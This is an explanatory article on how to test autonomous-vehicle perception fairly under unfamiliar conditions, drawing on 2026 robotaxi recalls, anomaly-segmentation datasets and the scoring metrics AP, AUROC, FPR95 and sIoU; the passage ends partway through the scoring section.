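# Testing the perception of autonomous vehicles on unfamiliar conditions: what makes a robustness test fair

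## What does "out of distribution" mean for a vehicle's perception?

An autonomous vehicle's perception system is software that turns camera, lidar and radar data into a description of the road, the objects on it and their motion. Most of it consists of machine-learning models trained on recorded drives. Those recordings don't cover every condition, so a car in service will encounter weather, objects and road layouts that are missing from its training data. Researchers call such input out-of-distribution (OOD), and robustness tests measure how well the software performs on it.

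Robotaxi operators had several public failures in 2026 that look like this, at least from outside. Three examples come from the safety defect reports that US manufacturers must file with the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo robotaxi that came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April, detected water it might be unable to cross, and drove on at reduced speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers six events in Phoenix that April in which Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers the smallest of the recalls, at 105 vehicles. In June, a Zoox robotaxi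 entered a fire scene obscured by heavy smoke, then braked hard while trying to steer away.

Not all of these were failures of perception. The Zoox case looks like one, since the company says its software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". So do the Phoenix events, in which the cars did not recognise the signs. In the flood, Waymo's car detected the water but wrongly decided to keep going, although the filing's phrase "potentially untraversable" leaves room for a perception system that registered water but could not tell how deep it was. In the Bay Area events, Waymo says the system gave other freeway hazards priority over the construction zone "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. The field for the cause of the defect is empty in all three filings, so an outsider can't sort the cases much more finely than this.

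Waymo's repair for the construction zones dealt with both explanations. From 16 June the company installed software that recognises such zones better and ranks them higher against other hazards, and it began to resume freeway service on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites a new recall filing that lists eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, then three on 9 November, none with a collision or an injury. California barred Waymo from its freeways, Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide, and at the end of November the company still had no final fix. A robustness test should be able to show in advance whether a repair that handles the incidents on file will also handle the next construction zone.

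### From the camera to the brakes

Engineers commonly build a driving system as a chain of separate components, called a modular stack. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes a stack with four components after the sensors: perception, prediction, planning and control. The input to perception might be a single frame from the front camera of a car nearing a closed freeway ramp.

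The camera delivers a grid of colour values. At about the same time, the lidar measures distances by timing laser pulses, and the radar measures distance and relative speed from radio echoes. Perception turns these data into something like a list of the objects around the vehicle. An object detector, a model that finds and classifies known kinds of road user, draws a box around each thing it has a class for, such as a car, pedestrian or cyclist. Another model may assign every pixel a class such as road, pavement or vegetation. Further software matches the boxes with the lidar points and with earlier frames, and an entry on the list might be a van 38 metres ahead, moving at 20 metres per second. Prediction estimates how each entry will change over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a path and a speed for the autonomous vehicle, and control converts them into steering, throttle and braking,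 by which time the vehicle has moved slightly and the next frame has arrived.

In the simplest version of this design, the planner receives the list but not the pixels. If the closure sign is not on the list and no map marks the closure, driving up the ramp is a sensible plan given the planner's information. In the flood case, the water apparently was on the list, but the plan was still bad.

An end-to-end driving model replaces all or most of the chain with one network that takes in sensor data and outputs a path or driving commands. Sinha and colleagues give the example of household robot arms, whose network goes directly from observations to actions. Such a network need not produce an intermediate list of objects that testers could compare with the truth. Some driving models do produce a map of objects as a side output, which helps with inspection, but the steering does not necessarily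 depend on it. If an end-to-end model had driven into the flood, it would have been much harder to tell whether perception or judgement had failed.

### Two ways for the road to differ from the record

Write $x$ for a camera frame and $y$ for the correct label of what is in it. The training set is a collection of $N$ such pairs, and statisticians treat the pairs as draws from a training distribution $p(x, y)$. That distribution splits into two factors:

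$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

The first factor, $p(x)$, is how often each kind of frame occurs, and the second, $p(y \mid x)$, is how likely each label is for a given frame.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes while the relation between inputs and labels, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. The standard example is a vision model trained on daytime images and then run at night. Dark frames go from rare to common, but the correct label for a pedestrian is still "pedestrian". *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) lists snow, fog, low light and failing sensors among the sources of covariate shift.

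Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 20% at night. On a test set where 2% of the pedestrians appear at night, it misses 1.38% overall. In a taxi that encounters half its pedestrians at night, the same detector misses 10.5%. The model and the correct labels are the same in both cases, and only the mix of frames differs. The high miss rate at night has a similar cause, because the model learned an approximation to the labelling rule from training frames, few of which were dark.

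The formula is an idealisation. Thick fog can completely hide a pedestrian in the image, and then no rule that relies on the pixels can detect her.

A semantic shift brings in a label outside the known set: $y \notin Y_{\text{train}}$, where $Y_{\text{train}}$ holds the classes the model learned. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) gives the example of a kangaroo, for a model whose training data contain only the usual objects of a city street. The trouble here is partly arithmetic. A typical classifier computes a raw score $z_k$ for each of its classes and converts the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax:

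$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

These probabilities add up to one over the known classes, so nothing is left for "none of these". If a kangaroo produces raw scores of 2.0 for pedestrian, 0.5 for cyclist and 0.1 for car, the classifier reports a pedestrian with 73% confidence. Sinha and colleagues note that networks of this type are often confidently wrong on OOD data. An object detector can usually also treat the region as background and report nothing, which is worse than a wrong label when the kangaroo is in the lane.

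The meaning of "semantic shift" varies between papers. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the term only for classes that were absent from training, which is the sense that matters for lost cargo and stray animals. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) also includes changes in how common the known classes are and in what a class means. Moving a pedestrian detector to a country with more people on foot would change how common a known class is without involving any unknown object.

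The two shifts can occur together. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as independent and gives the example of a vehicle that has learned to recognise cars by day. For that vehicle, a car at night is a covariate shift, a bicycle by day is a semantic shift, and a bicycle at night is both. Smoke is harder to categorise because it changes the appearance of the familiar fire engine behind it, but is also something a model may or may not have a class for. Zoox says its update enhanced an "existing capability" to detect heavy smoke, so smoke was presumably not new to the system before the recall.

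### Unfamiliar to the model, or outside the declared domain

OOD describes a relation between an input and a training set. A snowy street is ordinary for a model trained on Norwegian winters but OOD for one trained in Phoenix, so calling an image OOD is incomplete without naming the training set. The three recall filings do not describe the companies' training data, so nobody outside the companies can say whether the flood, the cones or the smoke was OOD for those cars, however odd the scenes may look.

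Nor does OOD mean rare on the road. In July 2026 the regulator complained of driverless cars that failed to recognise flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones; a press statement, NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, quotes the complaint. Emergency scenes, NHTSA told the developers in the same letter, "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" A city has fires every week, and a training set may still hold very few of them. (How much a frame must differ before it counts as OOD has no agreed answer, and some researchers doubt that the notion is well defined at all.)

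The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a manufacturer declares that its driving system is meant to work, such as particular streets, speeds and amounts of rain. The manufacturer chooses the ODD, whereas the training data determine what is OOD. Hodge and colleagues illustrate the difference with traffic signs. A Chinese sign lies outside the ODD of a car developed for the European market. A rare European sign that appears in only a handful of training images lies inside the ODD, but the model may never have learned it. Familiar input can produce errors too. Their third example is a sign that was in the training data but that the model failed to learn because of how its developers set up the training.

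| | Resembles the training data | Differs from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the declared domain | A dry city street at noon, for a model with thousands of hours of them | Snow on a route the manufacturer declares open in winter, for a model whose training data contain no snow |
| Outside the declared domain | An ordinary freeway, for a robotaxi that may no longer use freeways but whose model trained on them | A Chinese traffic sign, for a car developed for Europe |

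Robustness tests are mostly for cases like the snow in the upper right cell, which the manufacturer has promised to handle but the training data don't prepare the model for. The freeway in the lower left cell needs a different safeguard. A novelty detector (a method that scores how unfamiliar a pixel, object or image is) would not flag anything in the image, but a map is enough to keep the car away.

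A manufacturer can also move a scene from one row to the other without changing the model. Waymo did this on the day of the flood. As an interim remedy, it changed its maps and weather rules so that the cars' approved scope of operation excluded more of the conditions in which a fast road might flood. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. As far as the filing shows, what their models had learned about water did not change between 19 and 21 April.

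### Perceiving correctly and reporting novelty

Tests on unfamiliar conditions measure two different abilities, and a good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on the other. The first is perceiving correctly in those conditions. For example, a tester shows the model snowy scenes and counts the pedestrians it finds and misses. The second is reporting that something is unfamiliar. A novelty detector computes a score $s(x)$ and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The tester then checks whether it raises alarms on novel input and stays silent on familiar input.

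Suppose a car whose training data contained no snow drives in snow for the first time. Its perception system detects every pedestrian, and its novelty detector raises an alarm on every frame. Each component would get a perfect score in its own test, but a car that stopped at every alarm could not drive in snow at all. The dangerous case is when the perception system misses half the pedestrians and the novelty detector stays silent. Testing either component alone would reveal only half of that problem. Researchers disagree about whether a runtime monitor, the component that warns when a model's output should not be trusted, should react to novelty or to errors.

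The two abilities line up roughly with the two kinds of shift. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* observes that methods for adapting a model to new conditions aim at covariate shift, while OOD detection aims mostly at semantic shift. The split is practical, because a model can learn to find cars in snow but cannot identify a kangaroo without a class for one. At most, it can flag an unknown object. However, *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses foundation models, large models pretrained on very broad data, to flag both unfamiliar objects and unfamiliar lighting or weather.

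A word like "robust" covers both abilities, so a requirement has to state which one is needed and how much of it. Hodge and colleagues want developers to specify a false-alarm rate at a given detection rate, rather than just "a robust OOD detector".

### Recorded drives and live ones

An open-loop test runs the software on recorded data, so its output does not affect the data it receives next. In a closed-loop test, the system drives a simulated or real car, so its errors can affect what it encounters next.

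An open-loop test can play any driving system a recording in which a human driver stops at the edge of a flood. If the system plans to carry on, the tester may mark the plan as wrong, but the next frame still comes from the stopped car. In a closed-loop test, the same plan takes the car into the water, and the system must then handle views that no careful driver would have recorded. Small errors can build up in the same way. A car that drifts half a metre sees the road from an angle its training data may not contain, and may drift further. Sinha and colleagues have this feedback in mind when they argue for judging the whole robot, not just the model.

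Time matters even when the car's actions don't affect what it sees next. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, another Waymo recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer directing traffic and something then briefly blocked the officer from view. A test on separate images would accept "no officer visible" as the right answer for those moments, even though the car needed to keep track of the officer.

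Open-loop tests have a strong practical advantage because every method receives exactly the same frames and anyone with the recording can repeat the test. Two systems in a closed-loop test see different frames as soon as they steer differently, and the outcome may vary from run to run.

A fair robustness test must meet three requirements, and a test that does well on one may do badly on another. Its results must be comparable, so the competing methods need the same rules for training data, test scenes and scoring. They must be relevant to driving, meaning that a higher score should go with safer driving in the conditions the test covers. They must also be reproducible, so that another team can get the same result from what the first team published.

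## Where do the unfamiliar test scenes come from?

To test a novelty detector, researchers need scenes that contain something absent from the model's training data, with its pixels marked. Such scenes are rare in ordinary driving. For *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) recorded several hours of driving on public roads and marked each moment when a stray object appeared. Their dataset contains two sequences from those drives and 68 that they staged.

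Other teams have pasted objects into photographs, rendered them in a simulator, or searched for them on the web and in old driving logs. For most of the camera datasets, "never seen" means absent from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from European cities that most of the tested models trained on. Cityscapes has 19 scored classes, such as road, car and person, and an object that fits none of them counts as unknown.

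### Staging, web search, pasting, rendering and mining

LostAndFound, the oldest of these datasets, came from the carmaker Daimler. For *Lost and Found*, Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (2016) filmed 37 types of obstacle in 13 street settings with a stereo camera and labelled every tenth frame of 112 sequences, 2,104 frames in all. Annotators outlined each obstacle finely and the free road coarsely. The results exclude anything flatter than 5 cm as harmless. The team was testing a stereo method that detects whatever sticks out of the road surface, so the obstacles didn't have to be unfamiliar to a model. Some of the obstacles are children and bicycles, which also appear in Cityscapes.

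Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021), in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, removed those images along with some faulty labels. The remaining test set, LostAndFound-NoKnown, has 1,043 images showing 1,709 obstacles in seven categories.

The same researchers staged more varied scenes for the obstacle track of their own benchmark, also called SegmentMeIfYouCan. The track has 327 test images of German and Swiss roads, some of them dark or snowy, with 388 obstacles of 31 types, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. It labels anything enclosed by the drivable surface as an obstacle, whether or not a model has a class for it, and the score ignores everything beyond the road.

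Staging gives real light and shadows, but it limits the objects to what a person can carry onto a quiet street and quickly remove, which rules out a deer or a mattress flying off a truck on a freeway. For STU, two spotters watched the ends of a low-traffic road, a third person put down the objects, and a fourth drove past at no more than 50 km/h. If a vehicle approached, they stopped recording and cleared the road.

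For the anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, Chan and colleagues collected 100 photographs from the web, each showing a different place. The photographs contain 26 types of unknown object, including elephants, tractors and a piano. An object counts as an anomaly if it clearly fits no Cityscapes class, wherever it appears in the picture. Ambiguous regions, and background such as mountains, are left out of the scoring. Because people mostly photograph and upload what strikes them, a collection like this probably has too many striking objects, such as elephants, and too few ordinary ones, such as shreds of tyre. The unknown objects also fill 14% of all pixels, compared with 0.12% in the obstacle track. Bogdoll, Uhlemeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, point out that some of the objects are in the sky, where they pose no danger.

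Pasting unfamiliar objects into existing images takes much less work. In *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019) built the 1,000 test images of Fishyscapes Static by cutting objects of 12 classes, such as cows, sofas and aeroplanes, out of a general photo dataset and inserting them into Cityscapes images. Software chose the size and position of each object at random, placing mammals more often in the lower half of the image and birds and aeroplanes more often in the upper half. The mask used to cut out each object also serves as its label. The road, the camera and the weather stay familiar, except where the team added artificial fog. The images are less realistic, however, since a randomly placed sofa may float above a junction at the wrong scale.

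A simulator can place an object on the ground with correct lighting. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) introduced StreetHazards, which uses 250 object models in the driving simulator CARLA. The training images come from three simulated towns, the validation images from a fourth, and the 1,500 test images from two more. The tested network learns 12 classes, and a thirteenth, "anomaly", appears only in the test. The network also trains on rendered streets, so a good score is weak evidence that it would do well on photographs. Bogdoll and colleagues write that most of the objects lie where they don't matter for driving.

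The same 2019 paper also built a test from real images. It treated motorcycles, bicycles and trains as unknown and removed every image showing them from the training data. This method requires no new labels, but the "unknown" objects are ordinary traffic. The largest dataset of this kind, Vistas-NP, has 11,167 images in which the unknown objects are people.

Mining means searching existing recordings for unusual objects that the vehicle passed by chance. For *OpenAD*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2024) used a language model that accepts images to search five driving datasets for such objects, and people then checked its selections. *OpenAD* contains 2,000 scenes with 6,597 rare objects in 206 categories, plus 13,164 common objects. Some of the rare objects are familiar things in an unusual state, such as a car with its door open or a bicycle hanging from the back of a car. Others are open manholes,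 cement blocks and tangled wires.

These objects are in their real-world positions, which no other method can offer. However, people check only the scenes that the filter selects. Xia and colleagues report that existing language models have difficulty identifying open manholes and fallen wires, so the dataset may contain too few of the objects that machines tend to overlook.

| Dataset | Source of the unknown objects | Test size | Kinds of unknown object | Where errors count |
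|---|---|---|---|---|
| LostAndFound-NoKnown | Staged | 1,043 images | 7 categories | Road only |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacle track | Staged | 327 images | 31 types | Road only |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly track | Web photographs | 100 images | 26 types | Whole image, minus ambiguous regions |
| Fishyscapes Static | Pasted into Cityscapes | 1,000 images | 12 classes | Whole image, minus ambiguous regions |
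| StreetHazards | Rendered | 1,500 images | 250 object models | Whole image |
| OpenAD | Mined from driving logs | 2,000 scenes | 206 categories | Boxes around objects |

### Traces of the paste

A dog pasted into a street scene may be lit from a different direction than the street, and its outline may be too sharp. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* argues that software for spotting manipulated photographs could find such a dog without recognizing dogs or roads. A novelty detector could learn to do the same, and its score would then not measure how well it detects real lost cargo.

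Blum and colleagues foresaw this. They blended the objects into the scene, and included relabelled LostAndFound images so that a method that had only learned to find pasted patches would fail on real objects. They also produced the best evidence that the worry is justified, some of which counts against their own method.

The evidence comes from Fishyscapes Web, a companion dataset for which they planned to paste new objects from the internet every three months. Between the March and June 2019 editions, they made the pasted objects more realistic by adding motion blur, distance blur and a glow that imitates overexposure. They measured average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is high when the pixels of unknown objects get higher novelty scores than other pixels. The AP of the best version of their method, Embedding Density, fell from 78.9 to 41.9. Another method, a network with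 an extra output class trained on the regions that Cityscapes leaves unlabelled, rose from 52.9 to 56.8.

A clean experiment would have pasted the same objects both ways, but the June edition also had new objects. If those objects had simply been harder to spot, though, the second method should have done worse too, and it improved slightly. Blum and colleagues attribute the drop to sensitivity to visual appearance.

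On the real LostAndFound images, that version of Embedding Density scored 4.3. Part of the gap is due to the small size of the real obstacles, since random guessing scores 0.3 there, against 2.6 on the March edition. But another method, which scored only 27.7 in March, scored 34.3 on the real images, the highest of all the methods tested, so the March results would have been a poor basis for choosing a detector.

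Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025) left Fishyscapes Static out of their survey, *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, because many newer methods also train on pasted objects.

### A new object on a new road

Staged photographs don't have the marks left by pasting objects into images, but a team that stages new objects usually also uses a different camera, on different streets, in different weather. If a detector then fails, the cause may be one of these differences rather than the object.

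Shoeb and colleagues compared published results on two staged datasets. LostAndFound-NoKnown matches Cityscapes in camera settings, lighting and region. The obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan does not. These are the AP scores of six of the methods:

| Method | How it scores novelty | LostAndFound-NoKnown | Obstacle track |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixOOD | Compares features from a foundation model with those of known classes | 85.07 | 88.90 |
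| LR | Compares how well "unknown" and "known" explain a region | 83.70 | 92.00 |
| RbA | Flags pixels that no known class claims | 79.25 | 95.12 |
| JSRNet | Flags what differs from a learned reconstruction of the road | 74.17 | 28.09 |
| Embedding Density | Flags features that were rare in training | 61.70 | 0.82 |
| Maximum softmax | Flags pixels whose best class has a low probability | 30.14 | 15.72 |

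Embedding Density learns which internal features are common in Cityscapes and treats rare ones as signs of an anomaly. On a Cityscapes-like street, this separates a lost crate from the asphalt. On a snowy or unusually paved road, the surface itself has rare features, so the method can mistake it for an anomaly. JSRNet probably has the same difficulty, because it relies on having learned what a road looks like.

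Chan and colleagues also blame the unfamiliar road surfaces, and their counts fit this account. In the obstacle track, Embedding Density still found the objects but could no longer tell them from the road. It missed 145 of the 388 obstacles, hardly more than the 136 missed by the best method they tested. But it also flagged 10,972 regions that weren't obstacles, about 34 per image, compared with 151 in total for the best method.

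Whether these are errors depends on the purpose of the test. Snow is OOD for a model trained on Cityscapes, and a monitor that reports unfamiliar input could reasonably flag it. In the obstacle track, flagging snow counts as a false alarm because the labels depend only on whether the car can drive there.

The change of road may not explain the whole fall, because the two datasets differ in several other ways. The obstacle track has 31 types of object instead of seven. It also has about 330 scored road pixels for every obstacle pixel, against about 130 in LostAndFound. The higher ratio lowers AP even if the detector behaves identically. Suppose 62% of the pixels it flags on LostAndFound belong to obstacles. With the same hit and false-alarm rates, only about 39% would on the obstacle track. That drop is large, but far smaller than 0.82.

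The scored area can matter more than this. Chan and colleagues also ran Embedding Density on LostAndFound images relabelled for Fishyscapes, where the scored area includes buildings and trees as well as the road. Its AP there was 8.9, compared with 61.7 when only the road was scored. The images come from different parts of the dataset, but the camera, the country and the weather are the same.

These changes make any single ranking unreliable. Embedding Density beats the simple maximum softmax by a factor of two on LostAndFound but loses to it by a factor of 19 on the obstacle track. RbA leads the obstacle track but comes seventh on LostAndFound, where PixOOD leads. Averaging the scores from the two datasets doesn't solve the problem, because it puts LR first, although LR leads on neither, and leaves the top four methods within one point of each other.

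The rankings on the two datasets still partly match. Shoeb and colleagues list 16 methods with scores on both, and the same nine fill the top nine places on each. The rank correlation, where 1 would mean identical order and 0 no relation, is 0.80 over all 16 methods but 0.15 among the top nine. So the rankings agree on which methods are good but hardly at all on which is best, which is what researchers usually want to show in a new paper.

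A better design would vary the object and the road separately. OpenAD comes close. It records whether each object's category appeared in a given training set and whether each scene came from the same dataset as the training data, so testers can score familiar objects in unfamiliar places separately.

Xia and colleagues trained object detectors on nuScenes, one of the five source datasets, and tested them on scenes from all five. On familiar categories in nuScenes scenes, SparseBEV reached an average recall of 60.0%, compared with 36.5% for the older BEVDet. In scenes from the other four datasets, SparseBEV fell to 7.5% and BEVDet to 14.1%, so their ranking reversed even though the object categories were still familiar. On categories absent from training, both models scored essentially zero in all five datasets because they can only detect a fixed list of classes.

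### A few dozen types for an open-ended world

Suppose a novelty detector finds 29 of the obstacle track's 31 types of object and always misses the other two. If the 31 were a random sample of everything that can end up on a road, the standard 95% interval for the share of all types it can find, including those not in the dataset, would run from about 79% to 98%. Adding photographs of the same 31 types would barely narrow this interval, because the uncertainty comes from having only 31 types.

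The 31 objects are not a random sample, because somebody chose them and placed them on the road. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets are far too small to represent every possible anomaly, and warn against treating a score as a safety guarantee. LostAndFound-NoKnown has 1,709 obstacles, compared with 388 in the obstacle track, but it provides less extra evidence than those counts suggest. Its obstacles cover only seven categories and come from video, in which the same crate appears in frame after frame.

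OpenAD's 206 categories are an improvement in this respect, but a longer list can still mislead if the training data contain some of its entries. Nekrasov and colleagues raise this objection to CODA, an earlier mined dataset whose anomalies include traffic cones and barriers. For STU, they checked the miscellaneous objects and debris in two common training datasets and chose only objects that appear in neither. That check covers only those two datasets, and a foundation model trained on a large part of the internet has surely seen objects such as surfboards.

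### Saturation, and what newer datasets add

Shoeb and colleagues write that the available benchmark datasets "have saturated", meaning that the best methods score too high for the tests to separate them. The best AP in their survey on the obstacle track was 95.12. Wizwand, a website that compiles benchmark results, now lists a best score of 95.29 for the track's test set and 93.75 for the anomaly track. Its *SegmentMeIfYouCan* page gives 94.2 and 96.3 for the same two tracks. These compiled lists are a rough guide at best, but their top scores are all in the mid-nineties.

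The evidence of saturation is weaker for LostAndFound-NoKnown, where the best AP in the survey was 85.07 and Wizwand lists 89.3. Scores are lower when they count whole objects instead of pixels, so that a small brick counts as much as a large crate. On that measure, the best method in the survey reached 78.4 out of 100 on the obstacle track and 72.6 on LostAndFound. "Saturated" is a fair description of pixel scores on the obstacle track, but it doesn't mean that the methods find nearly every obstacle.

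Lidar benchmarks are far from saturated. STU has 51 test sequences and 19 validation sequences, recorded with eight cameras and a 128-beam lidar. Three annotators marked each lidar point as familiar, anomalous or unlabelled. "Unlabelled" covered doubtful points and objects such as parking meters, which appear in the training scans but which the model never learned to classify. Nekrasov and colleagues had noticed that current methods react strongly to such objects, and didn't want this to distort the score.

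They also addressed the change of road directly by adding a sequence without anomalies, recorded from their own vehicle, to the training data. Together with other recordings from a similar vehicle, this sequence raised the segmentation model's score on familiar classes in STU's streets from 42.8 to 52.7.

A scan has around 100,000 points, of which a few dozen belong to an anomaly. The best of five baseline methods was an ensemble, which trains several copies of a network and looks for disagreement between them. It reached an AP of 5.17. When its threshold was low enough to catch 95% of the anomalous points, it also flagged 58% of the familiar ones. In one example, the model confidently labelled a chair on the road as a vehicle. On the camera images of the obstacle track, an ensemble method came second to last of 25, with an AP of 1.06, so rankings evidently don't carry over between sensors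 either.

STU's labels reach 150 metres, but its scoring stops at 50 because the main training dataset, SemanticKITTI, has no labels beyond that distance. This limit matters on fast roads, since a car at 120 km/h covers 50 metres in 1.5 seconds. The scoring also skips objects with fewer than five lidar points, such as small objects far away.

Two later lidar papers, *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) and *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), test on both STU and SemanticKITTI. For SemanticKITTI, the 2026 paper treats leftover categories such as "other-object" as unknown. That category includes things like benches and bins, the kind of object that STU's annotators took care to exclude. If such objects remain unlabeled in the training scans, a high SemanticKITTI score may partly reflect the sensitivity that Nekrasov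 and colleagues noticed, so the STU result deserves more weight.

Video adds motion, which staged photographs mostly lack. *2COOOL* (AlShami, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes COOOL, a benchmark of more than 200 dashcam clips with labels on every frame. Its hazards include kangaroos, wild boars, smoke and plastic bags blowing across the road, none of which a team could easily stage. The labels also record how the human driver reacted, so a tester can check whether a model flagged a hazard before the driver braked. The clips come from one forward camera, without lidar, so they can't test a robotaxi's full set of sensors.

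## How is the detection of unknown objects scored?

A benchmark condenses the scores and labels of millions of pixels into a few metrics, and a method's rank can differ widely between them. Of the 16 methods on LostAndFound-NoKnown, LR has the second-best AP but the worst FPR95.

### Counting pixels

A detector flags every pixel whose score is above a threshold $\delta$. Let TP be the number of obstacle pixels it flags, FN the number it misses, FP the number of familiar pixels it flags by mistake, and TN the number of familiar pixels it leaves alone. Then:

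$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

Precision is the share of flagged pixels that belong to an obstacle. Recall is the share of obstacle pixels that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of familiar pixels that it flags.

A lower threshold raises recall, but it usually lets in more false alarms, so precision falls. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Another common measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the area under the curve of recall against FPR:

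$$\text{AP} = \int \text{precision}\; d(\text{recall}) \qquad \text{AUROC} = \int \text{recall}\; d(\text{FPR})$$

AUROC is also the probability that a randomly chosen positive example (here, an obstacle pixel) gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, as *SG-OIF* (2025), a paper on noisy image data, states. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 on any dataset, but an AP roughly equal to the obstacles' share of the pixels, which on a road is close to zero.

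FPR95 describes a single point on the curve. It is the false positive rate at the strictest threshold that still catches 95% of the obstacle pixels:

$$\text{FPR95} = \min_{\delta}\,\{\text{FPR}(\delta) : \text{recall}(\delta) \ge 0.95\}$$

Suppose the road in a set of test images covers 1,000,000 pixels, of which 2,000 belong to obstacles, and a method has an FPR95 of 1%. At the threshold where it detects 95% of obstacle pixels, it flags 1,900 of them, along with 1% of the other 998,000 pixels, which is 9,980. Its precision is 1,900 out of 11,880, or 16%, so about five out of six flagged pixels are false alarms. Yet the AUROC is at least 0.94, because the false alarms are few compared with the number of road pixels. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to choosing metrics for image analysis, shows a similar case, with an AUROC of 0.95 and an AP of 0.32.

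The precision at a given FPR95 therefore depends on how rare the unknown objects are. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis, 2025) reports an average FPR95 of 2.5% over five benchmarks, the lowest of the methods compared, with an average AP of 90.91. In the anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, where unknown objects fill about a seventh of the scored pixels, an FPR95 of 2.5% would mean a precision of 86% at that threshold, compared with 10% in the obstacle track.

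AP can also vary widely at the same FPR95. The example with 2,000 obstacle pixels has an FPR95 of 1%. Its AP would be about 8 if all 9,980 false alarms scored higher than every obstacle pixel, but about 96 if nearly all the flagged obstacle pixels scored higher than the false alarms.

Chan and colleagues made AP their main pixel measure because obstacle pixels are so rare, and Shoeb and colleagues prefer it to AUROC for the same reason. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject that reasoning. They show that the two measures can be written in nearly the same form. Pick an obstacle pixel at random and set the threshold $t$ at its score. Averaging over all such choices gives:

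$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_t\big[\text{FPR}(t)\big] \qquad \text{AP} = 1 - P(\text{familiar})\;\mathbb{E}_t\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{P(\text{score} > t)}\right]$$

The model-dependent difference between AUROC and AP is that AP divides by $P(\text{score} > t)$, the share of all pixels that the detector flags at threshold $t$. This share is tiny at a strict threshold, so false alarms there lower AP more. If a road pixel ranks just above an obstacle pixel, swapping them raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises AP more near the top.

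McDermott and colleagues were mainly concerned with medicine and fairness, but their conclusion matters for roads. When a miss is worse than a false alarm, they want a measure that gives more weight to mistakes among low scores, however rare the positives are. AP gives little weight to such mistakes, such as a crate that the detector gives a low score. FPR95 suits this purpose better because it depends on how the hard obstacle pixels rank, although it ignores the hardest 5%. AP still gives a better idea of how many alarms would be false. Publishing both, as the road benchmarks do, is sensible, but it doesn't fix the problem that both count pixels.

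### Counting obstacles

Suppose 1,900 of the same 2,000 obstacle pixels belong to one large obstacle and the other 100 to five small ones of 20 pixels each. A detector that finds only the large obstacle, with no false alarms, misses five of the six obstacles but still has a pixel recall of 95%, an FPR95 of zero and an AP of at least 95%.

Real obstacles vary in size much more than this. In the obstacle track, the smallest covers 18 pixels and the largest 77,435, so the largest counts as much in a pixel score as about 4,300 of the smallest. Chan and colleagues found that detectors completely missed small obstacles far more often than large ones. They therefore added measures that count components, which are connected groups of pixels with the same label.

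Let $k$ be a labelled obstacle and $\hat K(k)$ all the predicted regions that overlap it, taken together. The ordinary measure of fit is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels the two have in common divided by the number that either covers. Chan and colleagues use an adjusted version, sIoU, which removes $A(k)$, the pixels of all other labelled obstacles, from the union:

$$\text{sIoU}(k) = \frac{|k \cap \hat K(k)|}{|(k \cup \hat K(k)) \setminus A(k)|}$$

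The adjustment matters when a detector merges neighbouring objects. Suppose two boxes of 100 pixels each stand side by side with a two-pixel gap, and the detector marks boxes and gap as one region of 202 pixels. Each box then has an IoU of 0.50, although the detector has found both almost perfectly. The sIoU of each is 100 out of 102, or 0.98. Chan and colleagues argue that a car needs to detect which parts of the road are blocked, and that the number of separate objects matters less.

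False alarms need a measure that starts from the prediction. For a predicted region $\hat k$, the positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of its pixels that lie on labelled obstacles, $K(\hat k)$:

$$\text{PPV}(\hat k) = \frac{|\hat k \cap K(\hat k)|}{|\hat k|}$$

An obstacle counts as found (TP) if its sIoU exceeds an overlap threshold $\tau$, and otherwise as missed (FN). A predicted region counts as a false alarm (FP) if its PPV is $\tau$ or less. The F1 score combines the three counts:

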